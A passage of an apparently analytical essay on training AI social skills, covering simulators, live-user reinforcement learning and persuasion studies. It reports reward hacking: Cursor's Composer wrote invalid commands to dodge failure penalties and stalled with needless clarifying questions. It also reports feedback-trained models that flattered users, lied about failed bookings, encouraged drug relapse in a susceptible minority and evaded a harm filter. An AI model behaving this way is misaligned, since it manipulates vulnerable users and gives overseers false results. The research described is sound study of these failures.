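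Later systems have better partners, but these are still models. In *SocialRL*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained four small models to plan over whole conversations, with rewards that favour rapport early on and progress towards the goal in the middle. In tests with partners up to GPT-5.5, the models improved by an average of 9.2 percentage points across four sets of scenarios. People also judged goal achievement in 100 of the dialogues, and their judgements correlated with the automatic scores at 0.93. This suggests that the automatic scores can identify which dialogues went better, but the scores could still be inflated. In Yu's study, GPT-4o's scores correlated best with people's, at 0.87, for the model that GPT-4o overrated most.

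The other recent studies also used AI partners. *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026) used GPT-4o as the partner in all its main experiments, and *SAVOIR* (2026) tested its agent with a copy of itself and with GPT-4o, which was also the judge. In *One Model, All Roles* (2026), a single model learned by playing every character. These studies show that AI systems can get better at dealing with AI systems. In the three studies whose human checks are described above, people read or scored transcripts but never took part in the conversations, where they could have changed the subject or left.

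### Simulated listeners

Persuasion is easier to simulate than most social skills, because a model playing the listener can state its opinion before and after an argument. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to move a simulated listener along a seven-point scale from strong opposition to strong support. Over three rounds, it moved the listener by an average of 0.21 points before training and 0.38 points after. It also became more persuasive to two listeners it had not practised on.

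But the choice of listener mattered more than the training. Before any training, the same persuader moved Mistral-7B, one of the new listeners, by 1.34 points. If two language models differ this much in how easily they are persuaded, a developer can't use either to predict how far a person would move. The 45 people in the study only judged, from a total of 149 transcripts, whether the listener's changes of mind were reasonable.

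Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, tried to make listeners differ in the ways people do. They turned trials from London's Old Bailey into games in which a prosecutor presents evidence to a court, and told the simulated court to follow a particular rule for changing its mind. One such rule, from the economist David Grether, is

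odds of guilt after the evidence = (strength of the evidence)^β × (odds before)^α

where the strength is how many times likelier the evidence is if the defendant is guilty. With α = β = 1 this is Bayes' rule, the standard for rational belief. Suppose the court starts at odds of 1 to 4, a 20 per cent chance of guilt, and hears evidence eight times likelier under guilt. A Bayesian court moves to odds of 2 to 1, or 67 per cent. With β = 0.5 the court underreacts to evidence and reaches only 41 per cent, so a prosecutor who stops there loses.

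Small models that practised on a mixture of such courts changed beliefs by 2.5 to 12 per cent more than models that practised only on Bayesian courts, even when the listener was GPT-5-mini. Strouse's agents had similarly gained from practising with varied partners in Overcooked. But Strouse and colleagues then tested their agent with people, whereas the listener here was another model.

*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the listener a hidden reason for resisting. It may be certain of its view, feel that its identity is under attack, resent pressure or be torn. The listener is meant to become permanently resistant to any tactic repeated more than twice without progress. After each turn, the researchers asked a copy of the listener three questions, such as whether it was becoming more open to the proposal, and measured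 belief by the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". The persuader earned a reward for raising this measure and a larger one for getting agreement.

The trained persuader, a 4-billion-parameter model, won full acceptance in 52.5 per cent of 120 new scenarios, compared with 25.8 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 without special training. It had learned to ask about the listener's worries first and then move on to concrete plans. When other models played the listener, its success rate ranged from 45 to 75 per cent. Liu and colleagues did not test the model on people and say that whether the results transfer to them is an open question.

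The wildfire experiment is a reason to take that question seriously, because its log-trained system did worst with simulated residents but not with real people. The most encouraging evidence still comes from Hong, Lin and colleagues, whose agents learned partly from simulated replies and then did better with real users.

### Simulating particular people

A simulator could also copy actual individuals. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, then gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer as that person. On questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes, the simulations matched people's answers about 69 per cent of the time. People matched their own answers about 81 per cent of the time when asked again two weeks later, so the simulations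 did 85 per cent as well as the people themselves. Simulations given only a person's demographic details reached 71 per cent on the same relative measure, so much of the accuracy did not depend on the interview.

The simulations did less well in economic games, where people decide how to share or risk money. A later test of the general approach was also less favourable. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built simulations from people's answers to hundreds of questions and compared them with the same people in 19 new studies. The simulations' answers were 75 per cent accurate, no better than those based on demographics alone, and their correlation with the individuals' answers was only about 0.2. A simulation can score well by giving common answers while missing how individuals differ, which a negotiator has to discover.

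Binz, Akata and colleagues described a model called Centaur in *Nature* in 2025. They made it by fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter language model on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. In nearly every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data more accurately than specialised psychological models did. Its predictions also held up under some changes to the tasks.

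The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues doubt that Centaur works as a mind does. In their tests it could recall 256 digits, where people manage about seven. Other critics altered or removed the instructions and found that Centaur often still predicted the usual choices, which suggests that it relies partly on patterns in the sequence of answers. A simulator can be useful for practice without thinking as people do, but it has to be right about situations that its training data did not cover, because a learner will soon produce them.

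Both projects predict choices or answers to fixed questions, so they could help check whether a simulated buyer has plausible preferences. Neither built a conversation partner, so they don't show what that buyer would say in a conversation.

### Learning to exploit the simulator

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the reward's designer did not intend. A system that practises on a simulator can do this by finding messages that work on the simulator but not on people, or messages that the judge overrates. This can happen without any intention to cheat, because training selects whatever scores best, even when a mistake by the simulator or the judge raised the score.

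Suppose a system tries 100 sales pitches that all work equally well on people, and the simulator misjudges each one's success rate by a random amount, typically 5 percentage points. The pitch with the best score will look about 12.5 points better than it is. With 10,000 pitches, it will look about 19 points better. Simulators are attractive because they let a system try many pitches quickly, but each extra pitch is another chance to pick one that the simulator overrates.

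In a mild case from Liu's experiments, the researchers doubled the weight on the listener's measured belief. The best version of the persuader then raised that measure just as far as before, but won full acceptance in only 30.0 per cent of scenarios, down from 52.5 per cent. It had learned to make the listener feel receptive without getting a decision. The researchers could see the problem because the simulation also recorded acceptances. Detecting errors in the simulated acceptances would require evidence from outside the simulation.

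Researchers often check whether an agent has hacked its reward by testing it with different models. Yu and colleagues tried five partner models and five judge models, found gains with all of them and concluded that their agent had not hacked its reward. This check catches quirks of a single model, but not faults that the models share. Zhou and colleagues found that simulators from many companies were too cooperative in the same way.

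Suh and colleagues ran a stronger test because one of their simulators was fine-tuned on human conversations. The assistant trained with the plain role-player scored 88.5 out of 100 with that role-player and 72.9 with the fine-tuned simulator. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 88.7 and 82.5, respectively. That assistant also did best with a second fine-tuned simulator, built from later conversations with newer chatbots. Developers can run this check as fast as their computers allow, but only after someone has collected the human conversations.

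### How much human data the mixed approach needs

Both research groups favour using simulators for most of the practice and real people to check and correct the simulators. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. Suh and colleagues suggest periodically collecting some new human conversations and retraining the simulator on them.

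Building the simulator took the most data in Suh's case. Removing duplicates, other languages and stock requests from a log covering April 2023 to May 2024 left 301,396 conversations. The researchers trained the simulator on 268,636 of them and kept the rest for validation and testing. They used the data they had and did not measure the minimum needed. A company with 10,000 usable conversations a day would collect as many for training in about four weeks, and one that already has a large enough log could start immediately. Recorded salary negotiations with known outcomes are harder to find in such numbers. Park's interviews took over 2,000 hours of people's time, but only about two hours for each of the thousand people interviewed.

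Checking the result takes fewer people as long as the improvement is large. Each comparison in Suh's study involved at least 90 participants and had a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, enough to detect a win rate of 58 per cent. Because the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of participants, narrowing it to 1 point would take roughly 1,300 participants for every pair of assistants. A developer who improves a system in many small steps can't recruit that many people for each step and has to rely on the simulator between tests with people.

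The simulator also becomes less reliable as the learner changes. It is based on logs of how users respond to existing assistants, and an assistant that develops a new style will produce conversations unlike any in those logs. Suh and colleagues propose starting each practice session partway through a real conversation and simulating only the next few turns, before errors accumulate. They acknowledge that the assistant may then not learn moves whose benefits come later, such as asking a clarifying question. In a negotiation that lasts for weeks, a few simulated turns would never reach the deal. The developer would have to simulate the rest, with growing error, or wait for the real result.

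## Learning from live users in deployment

A seller has to test a new opening on one buyer after another. A deployed chatbot can test it on thousands of people in the same minute, so it matters much less that each of them reads and types slowly. The fourth premise of the bottleneck argument is that live interaction cannot be fast or parallel enough to remove the delay. This premise conflates throughput with feedback delay. Throughput is the number of interactions completed per unit of time, however long each one takes. Feedback delay is the time between an action and the result that shows whether it worked. Adding users raises throughput but does not change feedback delay.

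### Ten thousand conversations

Suppose a developer scores every conversation from 0 to 100 and wants to know which of two policies does better. Scores vary between conversations with a standard deviation of s, and the policies' true averages differ by d. After n conversations with each policy, the observed difference has a standard error of s√(2/n), which is roughly how far chance moves it. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance, the developer needs d to be about 2.8 standard errors. Solving d = 2.8 × s√(2/n) for n gives

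n = 2 × 2.8² × s²/d² ≈ 16 s²/d²

If s is 25 points and d is 1 point, the test takes 10,000 conversations with each policy. Detecting a difference of half a point would take 40,000.

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. The last row of the table below assumes that OpenAI tests a policy on 1 per cent of them and that each has one conversation a week, which is probably far too few.

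| Who holds the conversations | Conversations a day | Time to hold 10,000 | Time until all results are in, if each takes six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 30 | 333 days | about 17 months |
| A company's support desk | 10,000 | 1 day | six months and a day |
| ChatGPT, with 1 per cent of users | 1.7 million | 8 minutes | six months and 8 minutes |

ChatGPT has about 170 times the support desk's throughput here, but this saves only one day when the outcome takes six months to appear. Each round of learning requires trying something, seeing the result and changing the policy, so only two rounds fit in a year, regardless of volume.

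A service with plenty of traffic can test many policies side by side while it waits for results, but this makes up for only part of the loss. Suppose each round's candidates are variations on the last winner, their true quality has a standard deviation of 1 point, and the developer can measure it exactly. On average, the best of 1,000 candidates will be about 3.2 points better than the last winner, and the best of ten about 1.5 points better. Two rounds of 1,000 candidates therefore gain about 6.5 points, while five rounds of ten gain about 7.7 with a fortieth as many candidates. Starting a new batch every day does not solve this, because tomorrow's batch cannot build on the results of today's, which take six months to arrive.

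These figures apply to testing whether a change helped. Reinforcement learning adjusts many behaviors at once from the same conversations, so a model can learn more from a batch than a single comparison suggests. The developer still needs something like that comparison to know whether the new version is better.

### What users reveal as they type

Users reveal more about a reply by what they do next than by rating it with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, a paper from Meta, used GPT-4o to sort users' messages in WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI's models. About 27 per cent were opening requests and 40 per cent were new requests later in a conversation. Another 26.5 per cent tried the same request again with feedback, such as a correction or an added detail, and 4.8 per cent simply repeated it. Only 1.25 per cent expressed praise or satisfaction.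 After the fifth turn, 83 per cent of users' messages tried the same request again with feedback.

If ChatGPT's users each sent just ten messages a week, in the same proportions, they would make over three billion such attempts every week. Many of these would give developers more information than a rating. For example, a developer can learn from "Could you provide more details?" that the reply lacked detail, but a thumbs-down shows only that something was wrong with it.

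The Meta team turned these messages into training data in two ways. In the first, the model rewrote the reply that had disappointed the user, using the user's complaint, and was then trained to prefer the new version to the old. In the second, the model wrote 64 replies to a request. A reward model, which predicts how good a reply is, then picked the best and worst based on a short description of the user drawn from earlier chats. Ten people compared the trained models' replies with those of the original model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They preferred the model trained on rewrites 72.6 per cent of the time and the one trained on predicted rewards 74.0 per cent.

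However, raw feedback helped little. Training on the rewrites raised the model's win rate in an automated comparison by 2.5 points without a filter to remove poor ones, compared with 23.4 points with the filter. Some users give harmful feedback, and others contradict their own earlier requests. The model also learned more from conversations with 1,268 people than from a similar amount of material from ten people, which favours companies with many users.

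The experiment did not involve live learning. To avoid training on OpenAI's output, the researchers kept the users' messages but replaced OpenAI's replies with new ones written by Llama. A user's complaint might therefore follow a reply the user had never seen. A deployed system would not have this mismatch, because its users react to what it has just written.

Companies also run A/B tests, giving two versions of a system to randomly chosen groups of users and comparing the results. Before releasing an update to ChatGPT, OpenAI tests it this way with a small share of users and looks at ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Random assignment avoids the bias in recorded sales calls, where sellers choose who gets a discount.

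Training can optimise for the wrong thing even when a company measures user behaviour accurately. GitHub first built its programming assistant, Copilot, to get programmers to accept as many of its suggestions as possible. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that heavy emphasis on this measure can favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. The company therefore began counting how many suggested characters remained in the programmer's code later. The newer measure is closer to what programmers want, but it takes longer to observe.

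### A new version every five hours

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) is one of the most detailed published accounts of rapid learning from live users. It describes how Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool, trains its coding model, Composer. Cursor deploys the current version, collects billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from its interactions with users, and converts users' responses into rewards. It then adjusts the model, tests it to make sure nothing important has got worse, and releases the result. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor would complete about 1,750 rounds if it kept this up for a year.

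Speed also keeps the learning on-policy, or nearly so. Even then, the signal is noisy enough to need very large batches.

Cursor already trains Composer in simulated programming environments, and could train it on simulated users too. But Jackson and colleagues think a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, and that live training removes the errors a simulated person would introduce. In an A/B test on Composer 1.5, the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28 per cent, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent.

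These gains are small, and the post gives no starting levels or margins of error for them. If one message in ten had been a dissatisfied follow-up, a relative fall of 3.13 per cent would be about 0.3 percentage points. By the formula above, Cursor would need almost 150,000 messages with each version to detect it. A company with enough users can find many improvements this small, which no human programmer could learn from experience.

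Cursor had earlier used the method for Tab, its feature for completing code as a programmer types. In September 2025 it reported that a Tab model trained on programmers' live responses made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and had a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. The model had learned when not to make a suggestion, which it could not have learned from correct code alone. GitHub has also described using reinforcement learning and frequent updates to improve the part of Copilot that predicts a programmer's next edit.

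Composer also learned to exploit its rewards. At first, Cursor threw away examples in which Composer wrote an invalid command when trying to use a tool. Composer then began to write invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because this let it avoid the penalty for failing. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as bad results. Later, Composer began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor wanted it to ask good questions, but the reward did not penalize asking too many. The amount of editing fell sharply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

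Cursor argues in its post that live users make such cheating easier to catch, because people with work to finish will complain, while a simulation records a higher score. This is a real advantage in programming, where broken code soon causes trouble for the person who accepted it, but the advantage is weaker where users cannot tell whether a reply is good or only pleasing.

Programming is only partly a human-facing skill, but Cursor uses live users to train the human-facing part, which is working out what someone wants, when to ask and when to act. The fourth premise is false for this part, because Composer's users respond within an hour of an edit, and enough of them do so to fill a very large batch in a few hours.

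However, the delay will grow as the model improves. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work alone for hours before a user looks at the result. They think this feedback will arrive less often but be clearer, since the user will be judging finished work.

### What companies may use

Consumer chatbots generally let users opt out of training on their conversations. OpenAI trains on chats from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user opts out, and even then it may train on a conversation if the user rates a reply in it. Anthropic did not train on consumer chats by default until 2025, when it asked users to choose whether to allow it, with the setting already switched on. It said it would keep chats for up to five years if the user agreed, and for 30 days otherwise. By default, neither company trains on business customers' conversations.

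The European Union's data protection rules add further limits. They require a company to have a legal basis for using personal data, and they are stricter about sensitive matters such as health. They also protect people who never used the chatbot, such as a landlord whose emails a tenant pastes into it. The landlord has not agreed to the company's terms, even if the tenant has.

Refusals hardly affect throughput at this scale. If nine in ten of ChatGPT's users opted out, 120 million a week would remain, and the 8 minutes in the table would become about an hour and a half. The people who stay may differ from those who leave, but a larger problem for human-facing skills is that business accounts are excluded from training by default. Most sales calls, contract negotiations and staff appraisals happen in companies, so an AI laboratory often needs a separate agreement to use the conversations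 that would teach these skills. A company can still have a model trained on its own records for its own use, as the software firm that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied did with its support chats.

### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, noticeably more sycophantic. In trying to please people, it flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

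OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. For this update it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed memory and how recent the training data was. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made sycophancy worse because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. The company called this an early assessment and did not isolate how much the ratings contributed.

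Before the release, the automated tests generally looked good and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version, but some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage. It gave the automated and A/B test results more weight than the experts' impressions and released the new version.

A bigger A/B test would not have helped. A larger sample reduces the effect of chance, which is what the figure of 10,000 conversations accounts for. But if users rate flattery highly, more conversations will only make the company more certain that they like it. OpenAI acknowledged that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to show the problem in enough detail.

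Wider use exposed the problem within days, after the tests had missed it. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, and by Sunday its monitoring, which included user feedback, had made the problem clear. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday. By then it had already sent the faulty version to all its users, whereas a human seller who tries a bad opening offends only one buyer.

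In response, OpenAI promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results look good, to test for sycophancy, and sometimes to try new versions on volunteers first. Each of these steps takes time that extra traffic cannot shorten. Even before the episode, OpenAI had released only five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, or roughly one every ten weeks. Cursor could release a new Composer every five hours, and a lack of ChatGPT users cannot explain the difference.

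### Learning to manipulate a few

About six months before the GPT-4o episode, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training on ratings could have much worse effects. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model trained to behave safely, talk with simulated users who gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each batch of conversations, they trained the model to produce more replies like those rated well and fewer like those rated badly, then repeated the process with the new version.

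The conversations came in four kinds, each with a way to earn approval by doing harm:

- Users asking for something like therapy wanted encouragement to take drugs, steal or act violently. The model learned to give it.
- Users booking a trip could not see that the booking tool had failed. The model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip.
- Users wondering whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, would enjoy it at first and rate the model well. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
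- Users asking about politics liked agreement, and the model came to agree with even extreme views.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the model showed almost none at first in most of these settings. It also appeared in another model family, Gemma 2, at sizes up to 27 billion parameters.

Most people seeking help with an addiction would not reward a chatbot for telling them to relapse. Williams and colleagues therefore made most of the simulated therapy users respond well to honest advice and only a few reward encouragement to relapse. Even when those few made up 2 per cent of users, the model learned to recognise them from their background and encouraged them, while giving the others proper advice.

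Training on user approval can teach a model to manipulate people even if only a small minority are susceptible. Suppose a manipulative reply raises approval by 30 points among susceptible users and lowers it by 30 points among everyone else. If 2 per cent of users are susceptible, using it on everybody lowers average approval by 28.8 points, but using it only on the 2 per cent raises the average by 0.6 points. As long as the model can tell the groups apart, training favours the targeted policy, however small the minority. A company looking at the average would see a slight improvement, which it could confirm with about 28,000 conversations per version if the standard deviation were 25 points. A high volume of conversations therefore makes it easier to learn targeted manipulation too.

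The researchers tried to prevent the damage by mixing examples of safe behaviour into the training data, but this had little effect even when those examples made up three quarters of it. It did improve the model's scores on standard safety tests, which made the problem harder to find. They also used a second model to reject harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying about bookings and instead discouraged users from booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather in New York. The second model did not reliably classify this as harmful.

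Williams and colleagues simulated all the users in their study and designed the users' weaknesses. They describe their setup for users tempted to try something harmful as unrealistic. The study shows what training will do if some users reward harm, but not how many do. The researchers cite a concurrent study by Wen and others in which training on human ratings led models to mislead real evaluators about factual and coding questions. A milder form of the problem then appeared with the GPT-4o update, in a product with hundreds of millions of real users. In its account, OpenAI does not say that the model picked out vulnerable people, but does say that users' stored memories sometimes made the sycophancy worse.

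### Approval and benefit

A user rates a reply when they read it, usually before they have acted on it. In Silver and Sutton's terms, a thumbs-up for marriage advice is closer to human prejudgement than to a grounded reward, because nobody yet knows what effect the advice will have. The user may also lack information, like the traveller who cannot see the failed booking. Some people also like to hear that they are right, even when disagreement would help them more.

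Skills such as teaching and management can require risking the other person's approval. A good teacher makes a pupil struggle with a problem, and a good manager tells an employee that a report is not ready. A system that learns from immediate ratings may learn to give the pupil the answer and praise the report.

It often takes time to find out whether advice benefited a user. A company could ask users a month later whether they were glad they took the advice, but this would allow only about twelve rounds of learning a year, and many users would not answer. Developers can instead train on an early sign if they have evidence that it predicts the later result. They then have to keep checking that it does, because the model may find ways to produce the sign without the benefit. This is less of a problem in programming, where the early sign is closer to the later result. An edit that a user keeps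 has usually passed at least some test of whether it works.

### Conversations a chatbot never has

People write to ChatGPT because they want its help, so the model gets practice in advising people who already want to listen. When a user asks how to get a higher salary, the conversation includes the request and perhaps an email the model drafted, but the user and the employer negotiate elsewhere. The model gets no information about the employer's facial expressions, the counter-offer or the new salary unless the user comes back to report them.

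When a user asks ChatGPT for advice on negotiating with an employer, the employer is not in the conversation, and a billion more such requests would not change that. Consumer chatbot traffic also lacks disputes between two members of staff in which a manager has to hear both sides and then live with the decision. Rarity alone would not be a serious obstacle. If one ChatGPT conversation in 1,000 were an actual negotiation between the model and a person with opposing interests, the test on 1 per cent of users would take about six days to reach 10,000 negotiations, instead of 8 minutes.

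Purchases would give a clearer signal than ratings, but few are made through chatbots so far. 송 (2026) reported on the Korean news site Wikitree, in *챗GPT 유료 구독자 1억 명 넘었지만…Dots 문자 대화는 프로 요금제 전용*, that AI's share of payments on Black Friday was below 1 per cent. A chatbot that helps someone shop also gets little practice at selling, because it is working for the buyer.

This is beginning to change as companies release assistants that act for their users. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, from December 2026, describes assistants that look for a cheaper internet contract, start a refund request once the user approves, and find leads for a small business. Such an assistant may exchange messages with a shop or a possible customer, and could find out within days or weeks whether the refund arrived or the customer bought something. The people on the other side would then supply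 the feedback, and they may not know this or have agreed to it.

Existing traffic is well suited to teaching skills that users can judge during the conversation, such as asking for a missing detail, explaining something again more simply, or calming a customer whose order has gone wrong. A company that uses an AI system for support or text-based sales can also teach it to solve the customer's problem or close a small sale, if the company records the outcome and assigns policies at random. In these cases throughput is high, feedback takes minutes or days, and the fourth premise does not hold.

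It holds better for a skill such as negotiating a contract over several months or developing a junior employee. Few of these interactions reach an AI system, and their results take a long time to appear. Deploying more AI negotiators and managers would supply the missing conversations, but companies would first have to trust systems that had not yet learned from such conversations. Once they did, the systems could learn from thousands of cases at a time, but each result would still take months.

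## Persuasion as a test case

Researchers can measure whether an argument changed someone's mind about a policy by asking for their opinion before and after the person hears it. This takes only minutes, and researchers have used the method to test AI persuaders on tens of thousands of people. The experiments show how persuasive language models are and give some idea of how much of that ability came from practice with real people.

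### Training on changes of opinion

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults discuss politics with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with one of 707 political positions from 0 to 100, spent about nine minutes chatting with a model that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. An effect of 8 points means that their final ratings were, on average, 8 points closer to the model's position than those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

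The researchers tried two ways of making open models, whose weights anyone can download and retrain, more persuasive. One was to train the models further to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. The other used a reward model, a version of GPT-4o that they trained on 56,283 conversations to predict, from the conversation so far, how much the listener's opinion would move. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive.

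Without the reward model or imitation, the open models moved people's views by 7.3 points, according to the version of the paper that Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science*. The reward model added 2.3 points, while imitation added 0.3, which chance could explain. The reward model raised a small 8-billion-parameter model from about 6 points to about 9, level with a much larger version of GPT-4o.

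Imitation may have failed because some of the successful conversations were with people who were easy to persuade, which is also why it often fails in sales. The reward model could learn from the unsuccessful conversations too. But it was trained on six times as many conversations, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference in results came from the method.

Both methods used recorded conversations, so nobody had to respond to the persuading model while it improved. The recordings were unusually good, however, because each included a measurement of the listener's opinion before and after the conversation. At nine minutes each, 56,283 conversations take about 8,400 hours of people's time, but 1,000 people chatting at once could finish them in a working day.

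The reward model did much less for models that companies such as OpenAI had already trained extensively, adding 0.6 points on average to an effect of 9.8. The researchers suggest that these models' replies vary less, so the reward model has less to choose from. The developers' own training may also have taught the models some of the same things. Two versions of GPT-4o, released seven months apart and apparently the same size, differed by 3.5 points in a direct comparison. That is more than the 3.2 points the researchers would expect from training a model with a hundred times as much computation.

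### Debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with people who had a record of persuading others. Across four experiments, 6,923 listeners had 18,978 typed conversations with a person or an AI, without being told which. The first three experiments covered ten British policy questions, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers gave the AI persuaders, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructions but did not train them for the task.

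| Human persuaders | Background and preparation | Effect on opinions (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 selected laypeople | Top tenth of a persuasion tournament, with about 13 conversations each | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A median of about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | Semi-finalists or better at a major international competition, with about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
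| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the policy positions they expected to argue best, and the top performer in every group except the random laypeople won £1,000. Even so, when the researchers estimated each person's effect separately in the first two experiments, no human persuader reliably beat the AI average.

The canvassers, whose job is to ask the public for donations or support, did no better than the tournament's best laypeople. Canvassers don't usually work by typing to strangers, but the result fits the evidence from therapists that experience alone teaches people little.

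Coaching gave the debaters the feedback that canvassers and therapists often lack. They could see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the listener's view, read what the AI would have said at any point, and practise against it. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54 per cent more factual claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which chance could explain. In an analysis of the first two experiments together, the AI's lead over them was 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after. But each debater had only about 20 earlier conversations to review, and luck would have made it hard for them to tell which of their habits worked.

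### Claim density

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply, which averaged 54 words, while the AI replied in under a second with an average of 294 words. To test how much speed and length mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI to about the debaters' pace and limited its messages to about the same length as theirs. The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points.

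They attribute the AI's advantage to claim density, the number of checkable factual claims a persuader makes in a conversation. "The scheme cost £2 million last year" counts, but "the scheme is unfair" does not. The AI made about 37 claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 with the limits on speed and length.

The 2025 experiments had already pointed to this explanation. Hackenburg and colleagues gave models one of eight instructions, such as to tell stories, to appeal to the listener's moral values, or simply to be as persuasive as possible. The instruction to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the instruction simply to be persuasive. It also produced the most claims, and each extra claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion on average.

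In the contest with experts, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect between 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. The researchers also checked whether AI had an advantage beyond its larger number of claims. In simplified form, they fitted the equation

final opinion = a + b × log(claims) + c × AI + other factors

where AI is 1 if the persuader was an AI and 0 if it was a person. The logarithm makes a rise from 12 claims to 36 count as much as a rise from 4 to 12. If AI persuaders were also better at, say, judging what a listener cared about, c should be clearly above zero. The estimates were within 1.5 points of zero and not statistically significant, although the margins of error left room for a difference of up to about 3 points.

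This is good evidence but not conclusive, because nobody varied the number of claims alone. Slower, shorter messages also give listeners more time to think of objections. If the number of claims does matter, it is still unclear why. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that persuades a particular listener, or listeners might take many facts as a sign of a strong case.

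In the contest with experts, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and listeners mostly could not tell them apart. In the 2025 experiments, accuracy fell as persuasion rose. When told to provide facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.2 percentage points, while imitation raised it by 4.9 without making them more persuasive.

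The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), where several of the researchers work, offers a possible reason in *How do AI models persuade?* A model that keeps adding claims may run out of reliable ones. Falsehood itself did not seem to help, since a large Llama model became no more persuasive when the researchers told it to make facts up. But if a developer rewards a model only for changing opinions, the reward does nothing to discourage unreliable claims once the reliable ones run out.

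### How much of this came from live practice

General-purpose models beat experts at persuasion without any training for these contests. If persuasion required feedback on one's own attempts to change minds, the models should have done badly. Their training data included a vast amount of text about British policy, and much of their persuasiveness came from recalling it quickly.

Speed explains the AI's lead over the coached debaters, but not how the slowed AI matched some of the world's best. The slowed AI had more opportunities to speak, since its conversations averaged 6.4 turns and the debaters' averaged 4.7, but it still performed like people with years of competitive practice while restricted to human speed.

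A defender of the bottleneck argument can point out that live experiments had shaped the AI's instructions. The 2026 models were told to provide information because that had worked best on people in 2025, when the instruction added 2.3 points compared with simply asking the model to be persuasive. If it had the same effect in 2026, removing it would have halved the AI's lead over the uncoached debaters. The effect may have been larger, since the best models gained the most from the instruction in 2025.

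Finding a good instruction takes many conversations with people. If final opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, then by the earlier formula, detecting a 2.3-point advantage over the simple instruction takes about 1,900 conversations with each. Distinguishing the best instruction from the runner-up, which was 0.9 points behind, takes about 12,000 with each. People only have to supply this evidence once, because anyone can then give the instruction to a new model in a few words, and the model benefits without further practice.

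The effect of the models' general training is harder to account for, because a model may learn what people find convincing from the ratings they give its answers. These ratings are human feedback, even though they do not measure whether anyone changed their mind. The experiments therefore cannot show how well a model would persuade without human feedback.

These contests may also require little of what live practice teaches. A socially skilled persuader would presumably adapt to the listener, but giving models information about the person added only 0.4 points in 2025. Instructions to use deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about people's own experiences and listens without judging, worked worse than the simple instruction. Human persuaders who said they relied mainly on stories, shared values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts.

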